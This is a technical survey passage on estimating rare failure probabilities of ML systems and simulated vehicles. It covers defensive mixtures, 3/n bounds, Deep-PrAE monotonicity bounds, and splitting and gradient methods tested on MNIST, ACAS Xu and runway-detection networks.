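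## Searching for missed regions and bounding their probability

To find a failure region that the proposal misses, a tester needs information from another source, such as draws from a different distribution, a separate search for failures, or knowledge of how the system works.

### Mixing in the nominal distribution

A cheap precaution is to take a fixed share of the draws from the nominal distribution. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, calls the result a *defensive mixture*. With a nominal share λ, the proposal becomes

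q_λ(x) = λ·p(x) + (1 − λ)·q(x).

The second term is never negative, so q_λ(x) is at least λ·p(x), and the weight has an upper limit:

p(x)/q_λ(x) ≤ p(x)/(λ·p(x)) = 1/λ.

A share of 10% therefore caps every weight at 10 in any number of dimensions. The average squared failure-restricted weight is at most p(A)/λ, so for rare failures the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of plain Monte Carlo.

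In the two-tail example, the system fails at 4 or above and at −3.6 or below, and the proposal N(4,1) misses the lower region. If 1,000 of the 10,000 draws come from N(0,1) instead, the expected number of draws in the lower region is 1,000 × 0.000159 = 0.159, so about 15% of runs contain at least one. Each such draw has a weight of 10 and adds 10/10,000 = 0.001 to the estimate. A single one raises the estimate from 0.0000317 to 0.00103, more than five times the true probability of 0.000191.

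The table shows the effect of the nominal share for the same 10,000 draws.

| Nominal share λ | Largest possible weight | Runs that reach the lower region | Estimate after one such draw | True relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.6% | 0.0100 | 660% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 15% | 0.00103 | 209% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 55% | 0.00023 | 94% |
| 1 (plain Monte Carlo) | 1 | 80% | 0.0001 | 72% |

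With λ = 0.1, a run that reaches the lower region is easy to recognise, because one draw has 97% of the failure-restricted weight. The tester can then add a component near that draw and start again with a fresh sample. The other 85% of runs give an estimate of about 0.0000317 with a computed relative standard error of 2.3%, so their results give no sign of the missed region.

Hesterberg generally uses a share between 0.1 and 0.5 and suggests smaller values for estimating a small probability accurately. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) points out that a very large share makes the method little better than plain Monte Carlo. For proposals learned from data, *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives a bound with two terms. If δ is the share of a fixed "safe" density, one term is proportional to 1/δ and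 grows with the error of the learned density, and the other is δ/(1 − δ). The best share therefore shrinks as the learned density improves. A tester unaware of a missed region will overrate the learned density and choose too small a share.

*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) describes a stronger guarantee, which Owen and Zhou proved in 2000. It uses the mixture's components as *control variates*, quantities with a known average whose random fluctuations the tester can subtract from the estimate. The variance is then at most a fixed multiple of what the best single component would give, even if the tester does not know which one is best. If only the nominal component reaches a region, though, the variance is bounded only relative to that of plain Monte Carlo.

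The weight cap is more useful when the tester applies it only to the inputs that need it. In the camera example, the proposal shifts 784 irrelevant noise values, and 10,000 draws give a relative standard error of 50%. Suppose the tester keeps the ideal proposal for the driving conditions but draws the noise from its nominal distribution 10% of the time. Each failure-restricted weight is then at most ten times the failure probability, so the relative standard error is at most 3%. Drawing the whole input from the nominal distribution 10% of the time gives a much weaker guarantee, because it only caps the weights at 10, which is about 9,000 times the failure probability of 0.0011.

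Hesterberg's case study shows that knowledge of the system can make importance sampling much more efficient. In it, an electricity company has a probability of about 0.003 of running out of oil in winter. One terrible month or several moderately bad ones can cause a shortage. An equal mixture of the nominal distribution and a proposal aimed at a general shortage was 12 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo. Giving each of the seven possible combinations of three months its own component raised the factor to 55. Hesterberg warned that without the nominal component the weights would be unbounded, and that this might never be apparent from the observed weights.

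### Plain draws and the 3/n bound

Plain draws can also bound what the importance sample has missed. Let M be the nominal probability of some set of failures. The chance that n plain draws all miss that set is

(1 − M)ⁿ ≤ e^(−nM).

If M is above 3/n, this chance is below e^(−3), or 5%. A tester who sees no draw in the set can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that M is at most 3/n.

Before drawing any samples, the tester must decide which failures count as missed. One way is to count a failure as missed if its weight under the original proposal exceeds a cut-off. In the two-tail example, the weight is e^(8 − 4x), so with a cut-off of 1, every failure below x = 2 counts as missed. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of failures at 2 or above, and the plain draws bound the probability of failures below 2.

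A thousand clean draws bound the missed mass at 0.003, about a hundred times the estimate of 0.0000317. A sample of that size has an 85% chance of containing nothing from the lower region. Lowering the bound to the size of the estimate takes 95,000 clean draws, and lowering it to a tenth of that takes 950,000. Plain Monte Carlo would need 3.2 million draws to estimate a probability of 0.0000317 with a relative standard error of 10%. Ruling out a missed mass of 10% of the estimate therefore takes almost a third as many draws as estimating the probability without importance sampling.

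Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that sampling alone takes three billion clean runs to verify a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹. They also warn that an ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee if the tester stops as soon as the interval looks good. The 3/n rule, which gives 3/n as an upper bound on the probability after n clean draws, keeps its guarantee. If the true probability is M, the bound can be wrong only when the first 3/M draws are all clean, which has a probability of at most 5% wherever the tester stops.

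With n fixed in advance, the bound rises to 4.7/n if one draw lands in the set and 6.3/n if two do. A tester who extends the proposal to cover those failures needs new plain draws to bound the probability of the remaining missed failures, because the old draws influenced which failures still count as missed.

### An upper bound from capped weights

With a nominal share in the proposal, the weighted sample itself gives an upper bound on the whole failure probability. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − β,

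p(A) ≤ estimate + √(2V·ln(2/β)/n) + 7·ln(2/β) / (3λ(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the failure-restricted weights. The bound holds for any sample size without a normal approximation, and it allows for failures that no draw has reached.

In the two-tail example with λ = 0.1, 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, a typical run gives 0.0000317 for the first term, 0.000002 for the second and 0.0086 for the third. The total is a valid upper limit, but it is 45 times the true probability. Nearly all of it comes from the third term, which is about 8.6/(λn), where λn is the number of nominal draws. This term has the same form as the 3/n bound with a larger constant, so a better proposal cannot reduce it.

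Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated quadrotor whose state has 12 dimensions. They first learned a region meant to contain the failures, but it missed some. With a million draws, 850,000 of them nominal, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for plain Monte Carlo with the same number of draws. A reference estimate from 100 million draws was 0.0137. The incomplete region did no harm here because failures were common and so many draws were nominal.

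### Independent restarts

Repeating an adaptive search from different starting points may uncover other failure regions. If each restart finds a given region with probability r, k restarts all miss it with probability (1 − r)^k. By the earlier argument, if k restarts find no new region, r is at most 3/k for any missed region. This does not bound the region's probability under the nominal distribution.

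In the test problem with three failure regions, nearly every cross-entropy run missed the same one. Gao and Karniadakis could measure the error because they had a reference estimate from 100 million plain Monte Carlo draws, about 240 of which would have landed in the missed region.

Restarts are more informative if they use, for example, different initial distributions or severity scores. If two estimates differ by much more than their standard errors, at least one run has probably missed a region. The tester should then combine the proposals instead of averaging the estimates. Suppose one restart in the two-tail example ends at N(4,1) and another at N(−3.6,1). Their estimates are 0.0000317 and 0.000159, which average to half the true probability. A new sample from an equal mixture of the two proposals gives the correct 0.000191.

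### Adversarial search

A tester can also search for failures regardless of their probability, for example with an optimiser or with people who try to break the system. For each failure found, the tester computes the weight it would have under the proposal. In the two-tail example, a failure at −3.7 would have a weight of 8 billion, while the largest weight in a typical run is 0.000335. A single failure with so large a weight proves that the proposal neglects part of the failure set.

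A failure with a large weight does not show that the neglected region matters. A failure at −6.5 would have a weight of about 6 × 10¹⁴, but the nominal probability of falling at or below that point is only 4 × 10⁻¹¹. To measure a newly found region's contribution, the tester has to add a component there and sample again.

In high dimension, the check can also give a false alarm, because an optimiser tends to return unusual failures. Suppose the system fails beyond a plane in 784 dimensions, and the proposal is centred correctly but is 10% too wide in the 783 directions that do not affect failure. The failure closest to the origin is zero in all those directions, which together contribute a factor of about e^75 to its weight, compared with about e^7 for a typical failure. The tester can avoid this by starting a short Markov chain from the failure, as in splitting, and computing the weights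 only after the chain has reached more typical failures.

If every failure found has an ordinary weight, the proposal covers the failures that the search can find, which may be a small part of the total. Dietrich and colleagues note that common methods for finding individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. A search that follows the same severity score as the adaptation is likely to miss the same regions.

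### Planted failures

Planting failures tests the whole procedure against a known answer. The tester chooses a set of harmless inputs with a known nominal probability, relabels them as failures, and reruns the procedure from the beginning. The estimate should rise by the probability of the planted set.

In the two-tail example, suppose the tester plants failures between −3.6 and −3.5. Their nominal probability is 0.000074, but N(4,1) almost never samples there, so the estimate does not change and the fault is obvious. Planting failures between 3 and 3.2 would give false reassurance, because about 530 of 10,000 draws land there and the run estimates their probability with a relative standard error of about 4%.

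The tester must also choose how quickly the severity score rises towards a planted region. In Breitung's counterexample, splitting lost the main failure region because severity rose slowly in that direction. It would have found a planted region with a steep slope and so passed the test. If the procedure finds 20 out of 20 planted regions, it could still miss up to 14% of regions of the same kind, at 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to other kinds of region.

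### The limit for a black box

Suppose the system reveals only whether each input failed. Divide the inputs into 1/m cells, each with nominal probability m, and choose one cell at random to be the failure set. Until the tester happens to query that cell, every answer is "no failure", so the answers give no hint of where to look next. After n queries the tester has tried at most n cells. The chance of having found the failure is therefore at most

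n·m.

For m = 10⁻⁹ and n = 10⁶ queries, the probability of finding the cell is at most n·m, or one in a thousand. This limit applies to every search method, including adaptive ones. Plain Monte Carlo finds the cell with probability 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, which is close to n·m when n·m is small.

The argument also limits confidence bounds, because even the best search, which never tries the same cell twice, needs 0.95/m queries for a 95% chance of success. No method can therefore use n clean queries to establish a 95% upper bound on the missed mass below about 0.95/n. The 3/n rule is within a factor of about three of this limit.

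In real systems, failures are not randomly located, and the methods in earlier sections often find rare ones quickly because the severity score rises toward failure or because failures lie close together. Any guarantee better than 3/n requires an assumption of this kind or access to the system's internals.

Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, uses internal access to a program to divide its inputs according to the branches in its code. An automated solver then tries to prove that whole branches are safe. In their example, the program always returns "safe" for inputs below 50, and inputs of 50 or more have a probability of 0.0057. Once the solver has proved the first branch safe, the tester can sample only from the second. If n draws there are all clean, the failure probability is at most 0.0057 × 3/n. Reaching a bound of 10⁻⁹ therefore takes 17 million clean runs instead of three billion.

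DiSE determined the exact probability for 59 of 126 benchmark programs. It works only for programs with bounded integer inputs, and Ray and Thakkar had to exclude 158 of the original 601 programs that used features such as pointers or floating-point numbers. DiSE would not handle a typical neural network, which computes in floating point.

### Deep-PrAE: a bound based on monotonicity

*Deep-PrAE* makes an assumption about the shape of the failure set. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for Gaussian inputs, and Arief and colleagues later extended it to other light-tailed distributions. It estimates an upper bound on the failure probability, so any region the search misses makes the result too high rather than too low.

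The assumption is *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if the system fails at x, it also fails at every x′ at least as large as x in every coordinate. So if all inputs are non-negative and the system is safe at x, it is safe everywhere in the rectangle between the origin and x. With two inputs, a safe run at (3, 1) proves that (2, 1) is safe too. Safe runs at (3, 1) and (1, 4) do not determine whether (2, 2) is safe, because it lies in neither rectangle.

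The *monotone hull* is the union of the rectangles for all safe runs. Every failure lies outside it, so the nominal probability of the region outside the hull is an upper bound on p(A). The failed runs give a lower bound, because every input more extreme than a known failure must also fail.

The two-tail example shows how much this assumption can help. Its failure set is monotone outward from 0 on each side. A typical run from N(4,1) contains safe inputs up to almost exactly 4 but none below 0, so the whole negative side is undecided and the upper bound is about 0.5. A bound this large shows that the tester has not explored that side. One more safe run at −3.5 reduces the bound to 0.00026, while the true probability is 0.00019. Without the assumption, it would take about 19,000 clean plain draws just to reduce the bound on the missed mass to 0.000159.

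With many inputs, the hull has a jagged boundary with a very large number of dominating points, each of which would need its own component in the proposal. Arief and colleagues call the direct use of the hull the *lazy learner*. Deep-PrAE replaces the hull with a smoother set that a neural network learns:

1. Run the system on inputs from any sampler and record which ones fail.
2. Train a small neural network to give failures a high score and safe inputs a low one.
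3. Find the highest threshold for which every input that scores below it lies inside the hull. Treat all inputs at or above the threshold as possible failures.
4. Find the dominating points of this enlarged failure set.
5. Draw a new sample from a mixture with one component at each point, and estimate the probability of the enlarged set by importance sampling.

Under monotonicity, the enlarged set from step 3 contains every failure, including those in regions that no run has reached. A badly trained network or a poor sampler in step 1 can therefore loosen the bound but not invalidate it. Steps 3 and 4 require solving mixed-integer programs. This is possible because the network uses *ReLU* units, which output either zero or their input, so the network's output is piecewise linear in its input. Step 5 needs only the trained network, not the system itself.

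Arief and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of runs in step 1, the probability that the final estimate falls below (1 − ε)·p(A) can be kept under any chosen level. The number of draws needed in step 5 grows only polynomially with ln(1/p(A)).

### Tests with known answers

The first test has two inputs and two dominating points, with failure probabilities as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one of these points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, with a computed relative error mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE took its initial 10,000 runs from the same cross-entropy method, but its upper and lower bounds still contained the true value.

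The lazy learner's upper bounds were up to a hundred times higher than Deep-PrAE's. Its relative error reached more than 500%, so sampling noise from its many components is a likelier explanation than a larger set. Step 3 makes Deep-PrAE's set contain everything outside the hull, so the exact probability of that set must be at least as large as that of the lazy learner's.

In another test, failure occurs when the length of a five-input vector exceeds a limit, so every point on the boundary is a dominating point. At a failure probability of 1.18 × 10⁻⁸, cross-entropy estimates were too low even with 75 Gaussian components, although their computed errors looked small. Deep-PrAE used 49 to 153 components, depending on network size, and gave valid upper bounds. For a random walk of ten steps, its bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability.

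### The driving experiment

The largest test simulates a self-driving car that follows a human driver for 60 seconds. The human's throttle changes randomly every four seconds, which gives 15 Gaussian inputs. The self-driving car is controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of formulas for keeping a safe distance, not by a neural network. A crash occurs if the distance between the cars falls below zero. A parameter γ limits the self-driving car's braking to 2γ metres per second squared, so a higher γ makes crashes rarer.

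Each method had a budget of 10,000 samples, and plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes. When γ was 1, Deep-PrAE needed 42 components and the lazy learner needed 5,644. Deep-PrAE's relative error was about a third of the lazy learner's. The single-Gaussian cross-entropy method and splitting gave stable estimates, but these were lower than those from a 64-component mixture. Arief and colleagues take this as evidence that both methods' estimates were too low, since the mixture should err only by missing failures.

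They also report that 1,000 simulation runs, which take about 400 seconds, are enough to assess whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of about 1%. They estimate that plain Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months. The 1% is the bound's sampling error, not its distance from the crash probability. There was no reference estimate for this problem, so the experiment does not test whether the bounds contain the true value.

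The bound is also likely to become looser as the number of inputs grows. If the coordinates are independent, the chance that one nominal draw is at least as large as another in all d coordinates is 2^(−d), which is one in 32,768 for 15 inputs and about 10⁻²³⁶ for 784. For an image classifier, safe runs that resemble ordinary nominal draws would therefore leave the upper bound close to 1. Safe runs just on the safe side of the failure boundary are more useful, and Arief and colleagues say that the tightness of the bound depends mainly on the quality of the initial samples.

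### If monotonicity fails

If the failure set is not monotone, the upper bound can be too low. Suppose a system with one input fails at 4 or above and also between 3.6 and 3.8. A single safe run at 3.9 would wrongly imply that everything from 0 to 3.9 is safe. On the positive side, the upper bound would be at most 0.000048, while the true failure probability is 0.000118. The result omits the region between 3.6 and 3.8, and the small sampling error of the final step does not reflect the omission.

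A failed run inside the hull would refute the assumption, so a tester should always look for one. But in 15 dimensions, few pairs of runs are comparable in every coordinate, so finding no contradiction is weak evidence for the assumption.

For the driving problem, Arief and colleagues checked monotonicity by plotting crashes against two inputs at a time, with the other 13 held constant. They plotted only the 10 pairs among the first five inputs, out of 105 possible pairs, and every plot looked monotone after they reversed some axes. Such plots cannot rule out exceptions that involve three or more inputs or other values of the fixed inputs. For instance, harder braking early slows both cars, which might prevent a crash later.

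Arief and colleagues describe this problem as close to monotone and acknowledge that Deep-PrAE has no guarantee for systems that are not. They suggest training a network to map the inputs of such systems into a space where the failure set is monotone. The guarantee would then require the mapping to be correct for failures nobody has seen.

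## Tests on image classifiers and simulated vehicles

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to research on how often random changes to an input make a neural network fail, notes that most of this work is on image classification. In these tests, the nominal distribution is that of random noise added to a correctly classified image, and a failure is any noisy image that the network misclassifies.

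### The geometry of pixel noise

Many tests use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, so the classifier takes 784 inputs. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every pixel changes by a uniform random amount of up to 0.15 in either direction. The length of the noise vector is then about 2.42, with a standard deviation of 0.04, although the corners of the permitted range are 4.2 from the original image. Nearly all draws therefore lie in a thin shell around the image and differ mainly in direction.

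The closest misclassified image is usually much nearer to the original image than typical noise is. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) cite theory and experiments according to which random noise in d dimensions must be about √d times as large as a deliberately chosen change to alter the label. For MNIST, the factor is 28. If the boundary were a plane, a failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ under standard normal noise would put it 8.1 units from the image. Typical noise is longer, at 28 units, but it almost never points towards the boundary.

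These tests concern one image at a time. A failure probability averaged over a test set is seldom very small, because a few fragile images dominate it. If one image in a thousand fails half the time, the average is at least 0.0005, and plain Monte Carlo can estimate it.

### Splitting on small networks

The usual starting point is *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018). It uses splitting, which moves samples through rising levels of severity, because importance sampling scales poorly with the number of inputs. Severity is the highest raw score (*logit*) that the network gives to any wrong class, minus the logit of the right class. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026) still defined robustness by the same severity score and failure probability.

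Their first test used a small network with only six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had specified 500 properties that the network should satisfy. Formal verification, which proves whether any violation exists, had shown that 172 of the properties can be violated and 328 cannot. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Ten billion plain Monte Carlo draws found no violations of eight of the 172, so by the 3/n rule each of those eight probably has a failure probability below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

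Webb and colleagues checked their estimates against plain Monte Carlo only for probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, where plain Monte Carlo was accurate. The two methods largely agreed there, though splitting showed some bias for the rarer violations, depending on the settings. For the eight properties with the rarest violations, the verifier confirms that failures exist, but it doesn't show how probable they are or whether splitting reached all of them.

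The image tests used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. For each of ten test images, Webb and colleagues reduced the noise in steps, which made failures rarer. The splitting estimates matched plain Monte Carlo wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. Five billion plain draws give a relative standard error of at most 10% for probabilities down to 2 × 10⁻⁸. Below that, the main support for the estimates is that they continue the curve smoothly and hardly vary over 30 runs.

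They also tested a DenseNet with about two million parameters on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The reference estimates came from five million plain draws, enough for 10% accuracy only for probabilities above 2 × 10⁻⁵. In a further experiment on MNIST, they counted an image as robust only when the estimated probability fell below e^(−250), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is too small to check with plain draws.

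Accuracy depended on how many random moves each sample made per level. On MNIST, 250 moves gave acceptable results and 1,000 gave good ones, while CIFAR-10 needed more. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves each, a single level requires ten million runs of the network.

### A test with two samples

Later work tried to reduce this computation. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) tests whether the failure probability is below a chosen limit instead of estimating it precisely. At each step, its version of splitting discards only the least severe sample and replaces it with a copy of one of the others. The copy then makes a few dozen random moves, none of which may take it below the discarded sample's severity.

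With N samples, each step lowers the logarithm of the nominal probability above the threshold by 1/N on average. Because the steps follow a known distribution, the tester can calculate when to stop. With two samples, the tester can declare the failure probability below 10⁻³⁰ after 167 steps without a failure, with a 1% chance of wrongly passing a network at that limit. At 40 moves per step, this takes about 6,700 runs of the network.

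The calculation assumes that each replacement is an independent draw from everything above the threshold. With two samples, however, every replacement starts from the only survivor. If the moves are too short to cross between regions, both samples soon follow the same path, and the test covers at most one region.

Tit and colleagues compared the test with exact verification on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The verifier found violations in 112 of the 225 combinations of network and property. The two-sample test, with a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰, wrongly passed nine of those 112, or 8%, and made the same decisions in all ten repetitions.

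The paper attributes the nine errors to a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰ that was not low enough. For this to be right, the failure sets must have probabilities below 10⁻⁵⁰. The networks have five inputs, so if inputs are uniform over the permitted range, a cube with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ has sides one ten-billionth as long as the range. Some failure sets may be that small, but a test that misses the same region every time would produce the same nine errors. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because the verifier does not return probabilities.

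They also applied the test to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a limit of 10⁻¹⁵. For MobileNet with noise of up to 0.02 per pixel, the test passed 71 of 100 images and used an average of 1,388 network runs per image. By the 3/n rule, 1,388 plain Monte Carlo draws without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.002 on the failure probability. The stronger claim of 10⁻¹⁵ therefore depends on the severity score leading the samples to the failures that matter.

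### Using gradients

The random moves in these methods ignore something that a neural network provides cheaply, the gradient of its output with respect to its input. Tit and colleagues' 2023 method uses it, and replaces the sharp thresholds of splitting with a smooth series of distributions. Let V(x) be the amount by which x falls short of failure, so that V(x) = 0 for a failure and V(x) = −s(x) otherwise, where s(x) is the severity score. For β ≥ 0, define

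Z(β) = average of e^(−β·V(x)) under the nominal distribution.

Z(β) is 1 at β = 0. As β grows, the contribution of harmless inputs approaches zero, and Z(β) approaches the failure probability p(A). The method raises β in steps, estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbouring values of Z, and multiplies these estimates. For a step from β to β′, the estimate of Z(β′)/Z(β) is the average of e^(−(β′−β)·V(x)) over samples from the distribution proportional to p(x)·e^(−β·V(x)).

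Each ratio is a small importance sampling problem, so weights could degenerate if the steps were too large. The method prevents this by choosing each β′ so that the effective sample size (ESS) stays at a fixed share of the sample, typically 80% to 95%. The ESS is therefore high by design and provides no evidence about the result. Tit and colleagues mention Elvira and colleagues' criticism of the ESS but use the ESS as a practical rule for setting the steps.

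Between steps, the algorithm moves the samples by *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. It treats each sample as a particle with random momentum, uses the gradient to push it towards more severe inputs, and then accepts or rejects the new position. This moves samples further than random moves would for the same number of network runs.

On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units, the reference probability at a noise level of 0.15 was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The gradient method needed about ten moves per step to match this value. Splitting needed at least 500, and its estimates were far too low with few moves. The comparison uses the average logarithm of the estimate, so it describes a typical run. Tit and colleagues attribute such underestimates to a skewed distribution, in which rare high estimates offset many low ones.

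The comparison put splitting at a disadvantage, because its runs used at most 1,024 samples, and only 8 or 16 in the runs with the most moves, whereas Webb and colleagues' tests used 10,000. But on ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier with 11 million parameters, splitting returned zero even with many samples and moves, while the reference value was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

The MNIST reference value came from a longer run of the gradient method itself, with 4,096 samples, 200 moves per step and 200 repetitions. The other methods approached the same value as their settings improved, which is good evidence that the long run had converged. This agreement is weaker evidence that no failure region was missed, because all the methods start from the same noise and move toward higher values of the same severity score. At a noise level of 0.18, the reference value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. About 600 million plain draws could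 have checked it to within 10%, and Webb and colleagues had used eight times as many on a network of similar size.

The method was also more accurate than splitting on a problem with an exact answer, where the only failure region lies beyond a plane and has a probability of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹².

### Importance sampling guided by attacks

Tit and Furon (2024) returned to importance sampling in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*. They decide where to sample using an adversarial attack, an algorithm that looks for a small change that fools the network. In principle this suits the geometry of pixel noise, because shifting the proposal to the closest failure changes only one direction and leaves the weights even. They tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and acknowledge that it depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle inputs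 as large as ImageNet's. Finding one nearby failure also does not reveal whether there is a second failure region elsewhere.

### Learned severity scores

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these estimators, which changes the severity score. It trains a network to map images into a space where known failures and harmless inputs are separated, and scores each new input by its closeness to the failures. Splitting then generates inputs with progressively higher scores. On MNIST, the average absolute error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with conventional splitting, which consistently overestimated the failure probability. The reference values came from a million plain random draws per image, so they are accurate to 10% only for probabilities above 0.0001. The test therefore covers probabilities that are far easier to estimate than those in Tit and colleagues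 (2023).

The method derives its score from labelled failures, so it may give a low score to a type of failure absent from the labels and miss that region. It also counts an input as a failure when the score passes a threshold, so it estimates the right probability only if the inputs above that threshold match the misclassified ones.

Wang and colleagues prove that if no level's estimate is too high on average, the running estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 times the true value at any level. This guarantee holds even if the tester stops early, but it does not limit underestimates, such as those caused by a missed region.

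### Are the failure regions in pixel space separate?

None of these image studies tested whether the failures around an image form one connected region or several. Tit and colleagues (2023) note that when an attack finds a misclassified image, it is unclear whether that image is isolated or part of a large set.

The most detailed search, in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, found 100 dominating points around a single MNIST digit before stopping. The network's boundary was made of many flat pieces, so all 100 points could lie on the bent boundary of one connected region rather than in 100 separate regions.

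The estimates matched plain Monte Carlo at the higher noise levels, so any region the proposal missed there must have contributed little to the failure probability. There was no independent check at lower noise levels.

To check whether two failures from different runs belong to the same region, a tester can search for a path between them along which every image is misclassified and within the permitted noise. Finding one proves that they do, but a path may exist even if the search fails. Even a connected region can be hard to sample if the only path runs through very improbable images.

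The severity score is a more immediate concern because it has the same form as the score in Breitung's counterexample. It is the largest of several differences, one for each wrong class. In the counterexample, the score was the larger of two parts, and splitting followed the wrong one. For an image of a 4, the severity score might rise quickly at moderate noise as samples move towards being misread as 9, even though most actual failures are misreadings as 7. If all the samples moved towards 9, they would miss those failures.

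Running the estimator separately for each wrong class would test for this. MNIST would need nine runs, each using only the difference between one wrong class's score and the right one's. The overall failure probability is at least the largest of the nine true per-class probabilities and at most their sum. If the ordinary estimate is well below the largest of the nine per-class estimates, it has probably missed a class. The check cannot detect two separate regions with the same wrong label.

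### Simulated flights and drives

Vehicle tests usually describe a scenario with a few parameters, even when the network under test processes whole images. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. A flight simulator generated the images from two parameters, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. The network failed if it did not detect the runway in an image.

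The method runs the system at chosen points and fits a *surrogate*, a statistical model that takes little compute to run, predicts failure at all other points, and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Each round adds three points: one where the surrogate is uncertain, one to refine the predicted boundary between failure and safety, and one from the predicted failure region. At the end, the tester evaluates the surrogate on a 500 × 500 grid and adds up the nominal probability of the grid points where it predicts failure.

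After 999 runs, 571 of which were failures, the estimated failure probability was 0.0058, and it had settled after just over 400 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would have produced about six failures in 999 runs, giving a relative standard error of 41%. The surrogate predicted several separate failure regions. This is the clearest evidence of disconnected failures in these studies, but it concerns two flight parameters rather than pixels.

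The runway network had no reference estimate. About 17,000 plain runs would have given one with a relative standard error of 10%. Most of the error comes from places where the surrogate is wrong rather than from sampling noise, and a standard error computed from the grid would not include it.

Moss and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems with known answers, including one with two separate square failure regions. They repeated it with 90 runs per estimate, using different combinations of the three ways to pick points.

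| Points chosen by | Share of runs that failed | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Sampling predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
| Boundary refinement and predicted failures | 44% | 25% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

The version whose runs included the most failures had six times the relative error of the full method. Leaving out exploration raised the error from 3.6% to 25%. Moss and colleagues explain that boundary refinement alone tends to concentrate on a single failure region.

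With two parameters, weight degeneracy is a minor problem. A Gaussian proposal whose mean is off by a full standard deviation in both parameters adds 1 nat to the KL divergence and so multiplies the required number of draws by about 2.7. The same error in each of 784 pixels adds 392 nats. Exploration is also much easier with two parameters. A grid of about 1,000 runs can cover 32 values of each parameter when there are two, but only two values of each when there are ten.

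Runs can still miss a failure region narrower than the gaps between them, and the two-tail example shows that a region can be missed even with a single input. Choosing few parameters also leaves some failures out of the nominal distribution altogether. The runway estimate does not vary the weather, the time of day or the aircraft's roll angle, which Moss and colleagues suggest adding. They also warn that the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of flight conditions. In 2023, the method was already supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

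Neural bridge sampling (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) tests simulated vehicles using a series of intermediate distributions and moves samples with gradients, like the gradient method for images. It also trains a neural network to reshape neighbouring distributions so that they overlap more. It estimates the ratio of their normalising constants using samples from both, which reduces the variance. The samples still start from the nominal distribution and follow a severity score, so the method can lose a failure region at an early stage, as splitting can.

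*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses a neural network to build an importance sampling proposal for testing self-driving cars, and reports that this method needs 43 times fewer samples than the naive one. The method estimates the failure rate itself, while Deep-PrAE gives an upper bound under certain conditions. The paper warns that underestimating the true failure rate is dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

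Scenarios have many more inputs if random disturbances act at every time step. The F-16 test by Kruse and colleagues has 202 inputs: two starting angles and the random drift of the roll and pitch sensors while the aircraft recovers from a dive. The controller contains no neural network, but the test had a plain Monte Carlo reference and two failure types known in advance, so it could reveal both the low estimate and the proposals that produced only stalls.

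The table compares the main tests. The column on known regions refers to what the testers knew before they started.

| Test | Inputs | Lowest probability or limit | Reference at that level | Several regions known | Checks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car collisions, splitting (Webb and colleagues) | 6 | probably below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Proof that failures exist, but not their probability | No | Spread over 30 runs, effect of settings |
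| MNIST, splitting (Webb and colleagues) | 784 | limit of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ | None; plain Monte Carlo only for common failures | No | Spread over 30 runs, effect of settings |
| ACAS Xu, two samples (Tit and colleagues) | 5 | limit of 10⁻⁵⁰ | Proof that failures exist, but not their probability | No | Same decisions in ten runs |
| MNIST, gradients (Tit and colleagues) | 784 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Longer run of the same method | No | Spread over 100 runs |
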